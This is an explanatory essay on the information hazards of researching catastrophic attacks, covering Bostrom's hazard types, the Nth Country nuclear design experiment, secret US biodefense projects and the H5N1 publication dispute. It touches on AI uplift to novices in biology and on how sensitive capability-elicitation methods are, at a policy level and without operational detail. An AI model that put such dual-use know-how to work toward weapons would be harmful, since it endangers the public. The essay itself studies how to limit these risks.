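# Information hazards of researching which catastrophic attacks are possible

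## What information hazards are and why attack research creates them

An information hazard is a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in *Information Hazards* (2011) and catalogued its types, from spoiled endings to weapon designs. The hazard is most serious in research on catastrophic attacks, whether nuclear, biological or digital. Governments, companies and scientists study such attacks to defend against them. But to learn whether a defense would work, someone has to determine what an attacker could do, and the answer may be as useful to the attacker as to the defender.

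Attack knowledge is any knowledge that would help someone carry out an attack, from a hint to full instructions. A blueprint is attack knowledge so detailed that a capable person could act on it with little further research. Most disputes in this field concern the wide range of knowledge between a hint and a blueprint.

### Data, ideas and attention

Bostrom sorts information hazards partly by the kind of information shared. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprints for a thermonuclear bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details. His example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs.

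An attention hazard comes from drawing notice to something already known. A harmless modern example involves arXiv, a public archive of research papers. *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable* (2026), a paper on the ethics of studying the archive's files, points out that sensitive information buried among millions of files is technically public but hard to find. A researcher who runs an automated search gathers that information into a list, so the paper advises researchers to report totals and share few examples.

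There are countless ways to do harm, and Bostrom observes that an adversary has to search for the few that would work best. Defenders who focus their public discussion on their worst weaknesses do part of that search for the adversary. Clumsy suppression can make matters worse, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the secret is valuable. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

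One publication can pose all three hazards. If an editor removes the data, the idea remains, and a public dispute over the removal draws more attention to it.

### Why a society would want to know

The offense-defense balance is how easy it is to attack with a technology compared with defending against the attack. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) stresses that a balance exists only relative to a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. There is therefore no single answer to whether biology favors attackers, since defenses that would stop a lone amateur might fail against a state.

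Garfinkel and Dafoe also express the balance as a formula, in which *A* is what the attacker invests, *D* is what the defender invests, and *F(A, D)* is the success the attacker can expect. For a chosen level of success, the ratio is *D* divided by the smallest *A* that achieves it against that *D*. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome a defense that cost $1 million, the ratio is one third. If $100,000 is enough, the ratio is ten, and attack is far easier. The ratio can change as *D* grows, so a measurement at one level of spending may not hold at another. The difficulty is in *F*, because filling it in for a real technology requires knowing what an attacker's money would buy.

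Bostrom gave the best-known reason for wanting to know which catastrophic attacks are possible in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some gray, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Balls can't be put back, because technologies can't be uninvented. In his thought experiment "easy nukes", anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. In reality a bomb takes several kilograms of fissile material, which is hard to produce, and Bostrom counts that as luck.

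Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing harm, there is no dependable way to solve global coordination problems, and human motives vary so widely that a few people would choose destruction even if they would suffer greatly for it. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in global output of more than 50 percent that lasts over a decade.

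The protection a society needs depends on which kind of dangerous technology it discovers. Bostrom thinks only extremely effective policing, with surveillance to match, would suffice against a weapon that any individual could make. Domestic surveillance does little against a technology that rewards the state that strikes first, and the remedy there is global governance. Both remedies would take years to build, while the warning before a disaster might be days or hours, and Bostrom grants that both could serve a tyranny. A society would therefore want to know which kind of technology is more likely before it commits to either remedy.

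Bostrom calls it an open question whether the hypothesis is true. The economist Robin Hanson, in a reply titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that the world is becoming vulnerable in this way. He had yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with guns, germs, computer hacking or anything else, and he worries that reasoning from extreme, unlikely scenarios makes bad policy. Hanson's demand for evidence is fair, but records of past attacks are not enough to meet it, because they show what people have tried and a black ball would be something newly possible. Evidence about black balls has to come from studying attacks that nobody has yet carried out.

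### What each step of the research gives away

Such a study has several steps, and each creates knowledge of its own.

Asking whether an attack is possible already reveals where informed people suspect a weakness. The physicist Leo Szilard faced this problem after he conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and tried to persuade colleagues not to publish on it. According to Bostrom, Szilard could either withhold his reason and convince few of them, or explain it and spread the dangerous idea further.

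Besides the attack itself, searching for an attack produces a list of promising routes, a list of dead ends that a later searcher can skip, and often a method for finding further routes. Defenders do much of this searching through red-teaming, in which they play the attacker, with permission, to find weaknesses. In AI, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says rival parties share an interest in some work on assessing dangerous capabilities, but warns that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a system could be sensitive to share. It also says current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. A tester who finds nothing therefore has reason to search harder, with stronger methods.

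Confirming that an attack works removes the doubt that might have kept an attacker from spending years on it. In a laboratory, confirmation can also create the dangerous thing itself. Gain-of-function research, which consists of experiments that give an organism new or stronger properties, such as easier spread between hosts, carries both risks. The dispute over H5N1 influenza was about such experiments. Researchers can also confirm a danger without meaning to. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes how Australian researchers who wanted to control mouse populations reported in 2001 that an altered mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so the result raised doubts about vaccines for people. Another group at the same institution argued that anyone could have predicted the result. If they were right, the idea was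 already available, and the paper added proof and publicity.

Most rules govern reporting, which is the last step. A report can contain anything from working tools to the single sentence "it can be done", and even that sentence is informative. Bostrom notes that merely demonstrating that a nuclear bomb is possible makes it more likely that someone will try to build another. When Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in widely used cryptography in December 2026, they didn't name the algorithms, but they still disclosed that there were weaknesses to find.

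Withholding the rest gains time, and how much depends on independent rediscovery, which means someone else finding the same result without access to the first finder's work. Spies inside the Manhattan Project helped the Soviet Union build its first atomic bomb by 1949. Bostrom estimates that without them it would have taken at most another year or two. That is a short delay for some of the tightest secrecy in the history of science, although the Soviet Union was an unusually capable rival and knew after Hiroshima that a bomb could be built.

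### When publication helps the attacker

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) gives the most systematic account of whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more. It considers only deliberate misuse, leaving aside accidents and the general benefits of open science.

To judge how much publication helps an attacker, Shevlane and Dafoe first consider whether he would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it himself or hearing of it from other attackers. The likelier that is, the less harm publication does. Scientists often add that a rival team will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe reject that excuse because every team could use it, and say a researcher should ask what decision she would want the whole field to make. They then consider whether the attacker can use what he reads, since he has to notice the research, understand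 it and supply whatever it leaves out. Publication therefore most helps people who have the skill to apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves, a range of capability Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone".

That zone can change. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI language models can help people with little training in biology perform at or above expert level on computer-based tasks. If novices can get expertise from a model, more of them can use a published result. The authors described their finding as an attention hazard but published it because they thought concealment would hinder the safeguards they had called for.

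How much publication helps defenders also depends on whether they already knew of the problem and can use the information. Publication may alert them or prompt more people to look for a remedy, but this helps only if a remedy exists and can reach everyone who needs it at a tolerable cost.

Programmers can often repair a software flaw within weeks, the repair removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver the repair to users. Flaws are also common and fairly easy to find, so attackers may well discover them on their own. These facts make a reasonable case for publishing the flaw once the vendor has had time to prepare the repair.

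The case for publishing a weakness is weaker when it is hard to fix. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a flaw in the master-key systems of large buildings. By his own account, the only simple and complete remedy was to give up master keys, which would mean changing locks by hand worldwide. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. For some viruses, every attempt to make a vaccine has failed. The imbalance between helping attackers and helping defenders is even greater with nuclear weapons, since the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

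Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that the weaknesses much AI research exposes are more like flaws in locks, which are hard to fix, than flaws in software, which can be patched. Criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognizing each other by voice, which is useful and can't be patched. The conclusion rests on AI that imitates people, so it does not automatically apply to AI that finds software flaws, which may be fixable.

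### Openness against secrecy is too simple a choice

Shevlane and Dafoe compare whole fields, but Lewis and colleagues, writing about biology, argue that even within one field, deciding what to share is more complicated than choosing a point on a scale from open to secret. Much biological information is useful for both medicine and weapons, and most of it adds only a little to what is already public. The danger also depends on who is likely to misuse it. If the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, sharing what is easy to discover does little harm, because they probably know it or soon will. But if they are numerous and unskilled, the same information may give most of them something they would never have worked out themselves.

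Both secrecy and openness can also backfire. Under secrecy, well-meaning people may cause an accident because they don't know of the danger, and responders may be unable to prepare. Discussing a weapon openly can do harm even when the purpose is to condemn it. According to Lewis and colleagues, Japan concluded from the Geneva Protocol's public rejection of biological weapons that Western powers thought such weapons useful, and this encouraged the program that Japan used in the Second World War. They also report that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own program. In April 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the group's leader, wrote to a colleague that they had become aware of these weapons only because the enemy kept expressing concern about how easily they could be made.

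These cases show that alarm can move an enemy to act, but not that it usually does, because nobody has counted the public warnings that inspired no one. Starting a weapons program is also not the same as having a weapon. Al-Qaeda's program began with a budget of only $2,000 to $4,000.

In place of the single scale, Lewis and colleagues propose three principles:

- Anticipate the hazard before doing the work, when the choice of experiment is still open.
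- Consider how much the information would help both good and bad actors.
- Disclose it in the way that most disadvantages bad actors relative to good ones.

They give some specific advice on applying the principles. When an attack requires several pieces of knowledge, the piece that is hardest to discover is the most hazardous, and it may be a practical knack rather than an experimental result. Information that substitutes for money or equipment deserves extra care, as does information that a cheaper technique will soon make usable. Uncertainty about the danger is usually a reason for caution, since underestimating it does more harm than overestimating it. But they add that information that clarifies the size of a hazard is very valuable, and this is the argument for doing attack research at all.

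The third principle is the hardest to follow because it assumes there is a way to inform defenders without also informing attackers. Lewis and colleagues suggest checking who gets access to the details. Under this approach, called managed access, a gatekeeper vets applicants and gives the details only to those who pass.

### Three remedies

Managed access limits the spread of results that already exist. Researchers can also limit what they create and what each of them learns.

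Abstracted research uses models, totals or proxies to answer a question about attacks without working out a particular one. For example, Garfinkel and Dafoe's simple models suggest that as both sides invest more in finding software flaws, the advantage goes first to the attacker and later to the defender, and they did not need to identify a single flaw to make this argument. Experiments usually rely on a proxy task, which is a harmless task that needs skills similar to those of a harmful one. Researchers use proxy tasks to estimate uplift, which is how much a tool improves a person's performance on a harmful task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that directly studying AI assistance with weapons could breach national security laws or the treaties banning biological and chemical weapons, so researchers often measure help with something like culturing low-risk bacteria. They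 must then infer from the harmless task what would happen in the harmful one, and nobody can fully check that inference without doing the harmful task.

Compartmentalization gives each person only the knowledge they need, so a team can study a real attack even though few of its members could reproduce it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a strict version of the setting this requires, in which researchers work in secured facilities without personal devices. The paper proposes these precautions for policing limits on AI development, but they would also suit attack research. But whoever assembles the parts still learns the whole attack, and people who see only fragments have trouble noticing one another's mistakes.

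Unpublished research may go into full detail, but outsiders cannot test it because the person or body that keeps the results decides who may see them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns that an exception for hazardous information can become "a cover for selective opacity" unless somebody reviews each use of it. It proposes that a committee judge every restriction. The committee would include at least one safety reviewer unconnected to the study and, in most cases, an outside expert.

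A single project can combine all three by running a proxy task, showing each analyst only part of the data, and publishing totals while a holder keeps the records. This protects the details far better than the conclusion, because if the published totals imply that an attack is feasible, attackers can read them too.

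## Classified tests of what outsiders could build: the Nth Country Experiment and Project Bacchus

In the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from published sources. The study's conclusion became public, but its details stayed secret.

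The Nth Country Experiment was named after the "Nth country problem". American analysts began using the term after France became the fourth nuclear power in 1960, meaning that an unknown number of other states might follow. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there could be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s (National Security Archive, 2025). In *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment*, Dobson, Selden and Frank (1969) explained that the conditions under which states had built the bomb were fairly well known, but that nobody had looked closely at the minimum a new country would need.

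### A bomb design from open literature

The operating rules appear in Frank's *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (1967). The experiment was meant to find out whether "a few well trained people" could, with modest effort and no classified information, design a credible nuclear explosive. The explosion had to be "militarily significant". The rules did not define this term, but suggested that a handful of the weapons should noticeably affect a small nation's foreign relations.

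David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates, started half-time in May 1964. Robert Selden, a physicist doing his Army service, joined them full-time in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The three had specialized in beta decay, solid-state physics and liquid helium. Selden remembered trying to mention all the nuclear physics he knew at his job interview, and finding it odd that the interviewer didn't mind how little he knew.

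They could use any unclassified source, but they had to record each one. They also needed a high-level security clearance, because American law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person worked only from library books. So the three worked inside the laboratory's fence and all their notebooks were classified, but they tried to learn nothing from the weapons designers around them.

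The laboratory's staff acted as the Nth country's technical services. When the physicists wanted a calculation or an experiment, they wrote to a committee, which replied in writing. Nobody was to discuss the work with them in person, since a raised eyebrow could reveal that they were on the wrong track. According to Dobson and colleagues, the committee answered only what it was asked and did not warn the physicists when they were heading in the wrong direction.

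Some information reached the physicists anyway, and they recorded it. In 1965 a secretary hurried around their building collecting seminar notices that had apparently gone out before anyone had cleared them for release. The physicists concluded that the seminar's subject must matter to the laboratory. The notices alone might have meant little to them, so the attempt at secrecy created an attention hazard.

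### How the laboratory judged the design

The physicists submitted their final design in late 1966, after about three person-years of work. In April 1967 the laboratory gave the design a "hypothetical test", in which its test group told the physicists to assume that the device had exploded and reported what the instruments would have shown. The committee held a small party with a cake that read "Welcome to the Club", referring to the five countries that then had nuclear weapons.

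It is hard to establish whether the design would have worked. Two Livermore physicists, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, reviewed it using computer programs that the designers had not been allowed to see. The published version of their critique, edited by the weapons designer James Frank, has large gaps, but it shows that their calculations differed from the designers' on two figures and that they thought the designers' confidence in the size of the explosion was unwarranted. Decades later, Dobson told journalists that Frank had said the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the order of Hiroshima.

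In *No Experience Necessary*, Stober (2003) concluded that three researchers with no nuclear knowledge could design a working atom bomb. In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, the historian of nuclear secrecy Alex Wellerstein (2012) thought this went too far, because nothing in the released summary implied that anyone but the designers expected the bomb to work. He guessed that it would have produced a few kilotons at most. He also noted that American and Soviet designers owed their confidence to thousands of test explosions, which a beginner would not have.

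Records that the National Security Archive posted in 2025 weaken part of Wellerstein's case. In briefings in 1968, Frank told officials that the experiment had been a success, and a State Department notice of one briefing described the result as "a workable nuclear weapons design". Many in those audiences had clearances and could ask for the figures, so Frank could not easily have misled them. Still, the figures remain secret, and "success" may mean only that the laboratory found the design credible. An outsider can reasonably believe that the bomb would have exploded, but can't say how powerfully.

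### What the government released and kept back

Frank said that only two facts about the experiment were unclassified, namely that it had used only unclassified sources and that it had succeeded. Almost any further detail was classified. Disclosing the success was an odd choice for a government worried about proliferation, since it was the fact most likely to encourage another country. But five countries had built the bomb by 1967, so the news that a sixth could design one was probably of little use to a determined state.

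The Energy Department released parts of the summary report in the 1990s, after the National Security Archive asked for it. The released parts include the rules, some of the costs, the physicists' backgrounds and some of their record of possible leaks. The department withheld the main conclusions, nearly all of the design and the whole bibliography, even though every work in the bibliography was already public. The reviewers were protecting the selection of works, because three capable people had spent years finding out which publications were useful, and a reader with the list could skip that search.

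The 1969 report also lists questions that officials asked the physicists at briefings. One official asked what information they would now tell their spies to steal. The answer is not public. It would have identified the missing information an outsider most needed, helping spies choose what to steal and governments choose what to guard.

The experiment also left men who had known almost nothing about bombs able to design one. No censor could remove that knowledge from their memories, so the laboratory had to trust them. Selden joined Livermore's weapons designers and later became the Air Force's chief scientist, while Dobson went to teach physics at a college.

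### What the design did not include

If the laboratory judged the design correctly, secrecy was not a strong barrier to a state with a few good physicists. This does not show that anyone could build a bomb. Asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested they could not, because Livermore selected its postdoctoral researchers strictly and these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

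The three years they took are a poor guide to how long a real program would need for the design. They had Livermore's computers and senior staff to answer their requests, and they knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the wartime scientists at Los Alamos had not. But they worked mostly part-time, and Frank thought they missed the benefit of defending their ideas to skeptical colleagues. They also chose the harder of two known types of bomb, partly because it was more interesting. Eby and Germain remarked that a real government might care more about quick results.

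The experiment provided even less evidence about the rest of a weapons program. The physicists had to assume that any material could be made in any shape, which removed manufacturing from the problem, and the laboratory deliberately ignored the production of nuclear material. According to a cost estimate attached to the summary, these omitted steps would require a plant to make the material, costing about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, and a separate weapons factory with some 400 workers. The National Security Archive still considers access to nuclear material the greatest barrier to proliferation.

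The Nth Country Experiment also didn't examine which countries would want a bomb, or whether a terrorist group could use the result. Wellerstein notes that an explosion too small to interest an army could be large enough for terrorists, who would have little reason to attempt such an ambitious design. The experiment was therefore a poor test of what terrorists could build.

### The *Progressive* case

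The law that made the physicists' notebooks secret also applies to people who have never worked for the government. In 1979 the government used it against *The Progressive*, a political magazine. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with little scientific training, had used published literature, interviews and tours of weapons plants to write an article explaining how hydrogen bombs work. The editors wanted to publish the article to show how little the secrecy protected. The Department of Energy said it contained secret weapons information, regardless of where Morland had found it.

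Judge Robert Warren forbade publication in March. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, but he thought it might help a medium-sized nation develop a hydrogen bomb faster. He decided that a mistaken ruling against the government could do far more harm than one against the magazine.

The ban lasted six months. During the case, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a sensitive weapons report on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. It was there because officials had declassified it by mistake. Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, set out much of the disputed information in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. A small Madison paper printed the letter on September 16. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue.

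A court order against a magazine cannot bind everyone who can work out the same information. By suing, the government had also signaled that Morland had got something important right. Hansen's letter is weaker evidence of how soon somebody else would have reconstructed the idea without the lawsuit, because the lawsuit prompted him to write it.

In 1979 the government failed to keep the general idea of how a hydrogen bomb works secret after several people outside the government had understood it. That failure doesn't show that secrecy about hydrogen bombs had become useless, because an explanation of how a weapon works is a long way from a usable design. The Nth Country physicists were confident in their fission bomb, but they had written that they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without a test explosion.

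### Three secret biological projects

Livermore's experiment had left out purchasing and manufacture. Thirty years later, the Pentagon tested those steps for biological weapons in a secret study called Project Bacchus. *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) revealed the study and two other secret projects in *The New York Times* on September 4, 2001.

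For Bacchus, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Pentagon, set up a small production plant in an old recreation hall at the Nevada Test Site, using equipment anyone could buy. The plant made only harmless substitutes for a biological weapon, in two trial runs in 1999 and 2000. AlterNet's *A Visit to a Government Germ Factory* (2001) put the cost at $1.6 million, while *Nevada Test Site*, a page on the defense website GlobalSecurity.org, said roughly $1 million. Pentagon officials told the *Times* that the project showed how easily a terrorist group or hostile state could build such a plant.

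How easily outsiders could repeat Project Bacchus depends on who did the work, and the agency would not say how many people took part. Its spokeswoman told AlterNet that the job required some technical knowledge and that someone like her, with no such background, would find it difficult. Bacchus showed that the equipment was affordable and on sale, but the team didn't have to obtain a dangerous organism, handle it safely or turn it into a weapon, which are among the hardest steps.

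The project was also meant to test whether sensors outside the building could detect what was happening inside. Accounts of the result conflict. The spokeswoman said it was classified, and GlobalSecurity.org says the public doesn't know it. But emptywheel's blog post *Project BACUS Facility at Dugway Has Both Fermentation and Weaponization Capabilities* (2011) quotes a report that says the study found such a plant extremely difficult, if not impossible, for intelligence agencies to detect. If that is right, the conclusion is hazardous even without technical detail. Defenders can learn from it not to rely on sensors, but an attacker can also learn that a small plant would probably go unnoticed.

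In Clear Vision, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) studied a small Soviet germ bomb that it feared was for sale. When its spies failed to find or buy one, the agency had a contractor build a replica and test how well it dispersed a harmless substitute for the germs. The replica lacked a fuse and other parts that a working bomb would need.

Project Jefferson was a Defense Intelligence Agency plan to reproduce a modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described in a journal in 1997. The Russians had reported that the strain defeated their vaccine in hamsters, and the Pentagon wanted to know whether it would also defeat the vaccine American soldiers were receiving. Russia had promised a sample but never sent one. The CIA had earlier considered making the strain but hesitated because it had no specific report that an adversary was trying to turn the strain into a weapon. The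 Pentagon had not yet made the strain when the *Times* published its story.

The projects differed in how close they had to come to the real weapon. Researchers could use harmless substitutes to answer the questions about the factory and the bomb, but not to test whether a vaccine stops a particular strain. For Jefferson, the Pentagon would have had to make the strain it feared, although it would have been copying an existing strain rather than inventing one.

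### The dispute over the Biological Weapons Convention

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but lets countries work on defenses. The White House said the three projects were defensive and fully complied with the treaty, and the Pentagon said that lawyers and several government departments had reviewed its work. Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former chief lawyer of the US arms control agency, called this reading of the treaty a "gross misrepresentation", as Brugger reported in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*.

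Much of the legal argument concerns the treaty's first article, which Tucker examines in *Biological Threat Assessment*. The article lets a country keep germs and toxins if their types and quantities are justified by a peaceful or protective purpose. Its ban on weapons and delivery equipment has no such exception. Bacchus and Jefferson could therefore be defended on protective grounds, but several international lawyers argued that Clear Vision could not, because the treaty forbids making a germ bomb for any reason. The CIA's best answer was that a bomb without a fuse is not a weapon. Officials in Washington argued over this after the tests without reaching agreement.

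The Biological Weapons Convention never uses the word "research", so it gives little help in judging which research is allowed. Milton Leitenberg, a scholar of biological weapons, recounts in *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* that a 1969 British draft would have banned research aimed at producing such weapons, but that American and Soviet diplomats left the ban out. The White House order that ended the American offensive program that same year still allowed any offensive research needed to work out defenses. Leitenberg asks how the United States could then tell that another country's program was offensive. The usual test is intent, which he found people judge largely by what they already suspect of the country doing the experiment.

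This is why critics feared that secret defensive work would look offensive to rivals. Tucker describes a "biological security dilemma" in which states respond to one another's capabilities because they can't see intentions, so each side's precautions give the other a reason to start or expand its own program. The United States had also left the three projects out of the yearly declarations that treaty members exchange to build trust. Tucker thought Washington would almost certainly have accused Iran of a violation if Iran had done the same in secret. In 1993, Russia's foreign intelligence service had published a list of signs of a biological weapons program that included secret biomedical research.

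There is little evidence that the projects alarmed other countries. Brugger found that foreign governments said little in public, although one European official complained that the revelations would make it easier for others to pass off their own work as defensive. The Acronym Institute (2001), a disarmament group, lists an Associated Press report that the anthrax plan worried Russians. The attacks of September 11 came a week after the story broke and probably cut the debate short. *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* argues that such projects make biological attacks more likely by weakening the norm against deliberately causing disease. That is plausible, but nobody has identified a foreign program that began because of Bacchus, Clear Vision or Jefferson.

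Secrecy also limited oversight within the government. The Pentagon never reported Bacchus to the White House, and former officials told Miller and colleagues that the White House had not known the full scope of the secret work. One former senior White House official conceded that somebody should have been responsible for checking that the projects were effective and consistent with the country's arms control promises.

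Tucker also doubted that inventing new germs to study them would teach defenders much. Analysts tend to assume an enemy would approach a problem the way they would, so they may prepare for an attack that nobody is planning. He thought the knowledge was most likely to leak through trusted insiders, who could smuggle out a sample in a small vial. He would have let the government reproduce a germ that another country had already made, but only rarely and with the president's approval.

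James Leonard, who led the American delegation that negotiated the treaty, called the secret research "foolish, but not illegal". He thought research on germs or munitions could be justified but should be open to scrutiny by scientists and the public. Tucker proposed a less open approach, in which the United States would declare every biodefense project, including the classified ones, but withhold technical details that could help an attacker. Livermore had done much the same with the Nth Country Experiment. But a list of biodefense projects would reveal more, because each entry would point to a weakness that worried the government. Many American security officials had already objected to proposed treaty inspections on the same grounds, saying that inspections would give adversaries a road map to the country's most serious vulnerabilities.

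## Publishing or withholding biological results: H5N1 influenza and botulinum toxin H

The Pentagon and the CIA made their germ projects secret before anyone started work. University biologists usually face the question of secrecy after they have submitted a paper, when reviewers have copies and colleagues have heard the results at a conference. In 2011 and 2012 the US government tried at that stage to keep the details of two influenza papers out of print, but gave up. In 2013 a journal withheld part of a discovery about botulinum toxin, the poison that causes botulism, and the secrecy made an error harder to find.

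The Australian mousepox paper of 2001 had already raised the problem. The Australian government thought publication was safer, partly because another laboratory might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realizing what it could produce. According to Lewis and colleagues, critics saw only danger in explaining how someone might alter smallpox. Other experts thought the paper improved security by prompting work on smallpox drugs. In 2004 the United States set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to advise on such cases. In 2011 the board advised against publishing research in full for the first time.

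### Two papers on bird flu

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that seldom infects people. When Lewis and colleagues wrote in 2018, the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 860 human cases since 2003, 454 of them fatal. The true death rate is probably lower, because mild cases often go uncounted. But the 1918 influenza pandemic killed at least 50 million people with a death rate of only about 2.5 percent. H5N1 had so far not caused a pandemic because it did not spread easily from person to person.

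In September 2011, Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference in Malta that his group had made an H5N1 virus that was contagious among laboratory mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached the same general conclusion with a different type of experiment. The US government had paid for the research. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

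The government asked its advisory board to review both papers. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals print the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board could not enforce this, but the journals agreed to wait. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary 60-day halt to such experiments so that governments and scientists could discuss them.

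The WHO convened 22 people in Geneva in February, most of them influenza specialists. They favored publishing both papers in full after a delay. At the end of March the advisory board considered revised versions and reversed itself, voting unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Members said the revisions had made the risks clearer and that they had heard new evidence, some of it in a confidential briefing, about the research's benefits for tracking the virus. The government had also just issued a policy for reviewing such research at an earlier stage. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained in a letter that officials had arranged the meeting to produce the result they wanted.

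Dutch officials still required Fouchier to get an export license before sending the revised manuscript to an American journal, because they considered it sensitive technology under European rules against the spread of weapons. Fouchier argued that the rules exempted basic science, and at first he threatened to send it without a license. He then applied under protest, and the government granted the license in April. A Dutch court upheld the license requirement in 2013. An appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether the government had been right to require a license, so the dispute left no clear precedent.

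*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The halt in research was planned to last 60 days but lasted a year. It ended in January 2013, a month before the US government released new rules for research on H5N1 and other dangerous agents, as Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

### Why redaction failed

The board's advice assumed that someone would pass the missing details to the scientists and health officials who needed them. *Science* would cooperate only if there was a written plan for doing this. No system for sharing the details existed, and the US government did not manage to create one in the three months before the board met again.

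American policy had no suitable category for the papers. Lewis and colleagues quote a 1985 government policy that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Governments relied on classification or export control for exceptions. Classification would have kept the details from most of the world's influenza laboratories, including many that tracked the virus.

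Officials designing a new system would have had to decide who qualified to receive the details, who would vet the recipients, who would hold the details and what would happen if a recipient passed them on. A short list of recipients was hard to justify because H5N1 was infecting poultry and people in countries such as Indonesia, Vietnam and Egypt, whose health officials had one of the strongest claims to the information. These countries also supplied virus samples that influenza research depends on, and Indonesia had already stopped sharing samples for a time because it thought it received too little in return. Excluding such countries could have made the virus harder to track, but each additional recipient would have made a leak more likely.

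Redaction also came too late to protect the idea. The board wanted the journals to print the conclusion that H5N1 could become transmissible among mammals, so its advice would have protected only the data. Meanwhile, readers learned from months of headlines that the data were worth having and which two laboratories had them. Lewis and colleagues add that such a late public dispute can reward scientists who want notoriety or citations.

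Secrecy also made the debate less accurate. Fouchier had described his virus to a journalist as probably one of the most dangerous anyone could make, and few people outside the review had read his paper. Many assumed the virus killed laboratory animals as readily as it spread among them. He later explained that the animals that caught it through the air had not died. If more specialists had been able to read the paper in autumn 2011, they could have corrected the mistake months earlier.

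Partial publication may still work in other cases. The board tried to improvise it for papers that were already famous, when no organization was ready to hold the withheld details. Biologists later made managed access work for a study of AI-designed proteins.

### The promised benefit to surveillance

Supporters of publication said the details would help people who monitor bird flu. Laboratories that know which genetic changes help H5N1 spread among mammals can look for those changes in viruses from poultry and people and give early warning. This hope was reasonable because, according to Lewis and colleagues, every change in Fouchier's virus already existed in some natural strain, although no single strain had them all.

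Such a warning works only if someone collects samples, reads their genetic sequences quickly and shares the results. The changes must also have much the same effect in a new strain as in the one the experimenters used. The H5N1 outbreak in American dairy cattle tested all these conditions.

In early 2024, veterinarians in Texas noticed that cows were eating less and giving less milk. Federal laboratories confirmed H5N1 in March. Later genetic studies suggested that the virus had entered cattle around the end of 2023 and spread for months before anyone identified it. A list of dangerous mutations could not have shortened that delay, because nobody was routinely testing cows for influenza. When the Department of Agriculture first released a large set of virus sequences, it left out the exact dates and places that outside scientists needed to track the spread. The virus also appeared to spread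 largely through milk and milking equipment, which experiments on airborne transmission had not addressed.

Knowledge of the mutations was more useful once samples arrived. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) checked viruses from infected farm workers for the changes scientists already knew about. It judged the risk to the general public to be low partly because it found few worrying changes. The CDC did find a change associated with adaptation to mammals in the virus from the first infected worker in Texas, but scientists had known about that change before 2011, so this example does not count in favor of the disputed papers. Laboratory work on the cattle strain indicated that a change can have different effects in different strains, which limits what anyone can infer from a list based on older viruses.

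The CDC assessed the strain more directly by infecting ferrets, which researchers often use to study human influenza, with the virus from the Texas worker. The virus made them severely ill but spread less efficiently through the air than seasonal influenza does. The experiment gave health officials useful information about the danger without anyone having to create a more dangerous virus. However, it could not show what the virus might become, the question Fouchier and Kawaoka had asked.

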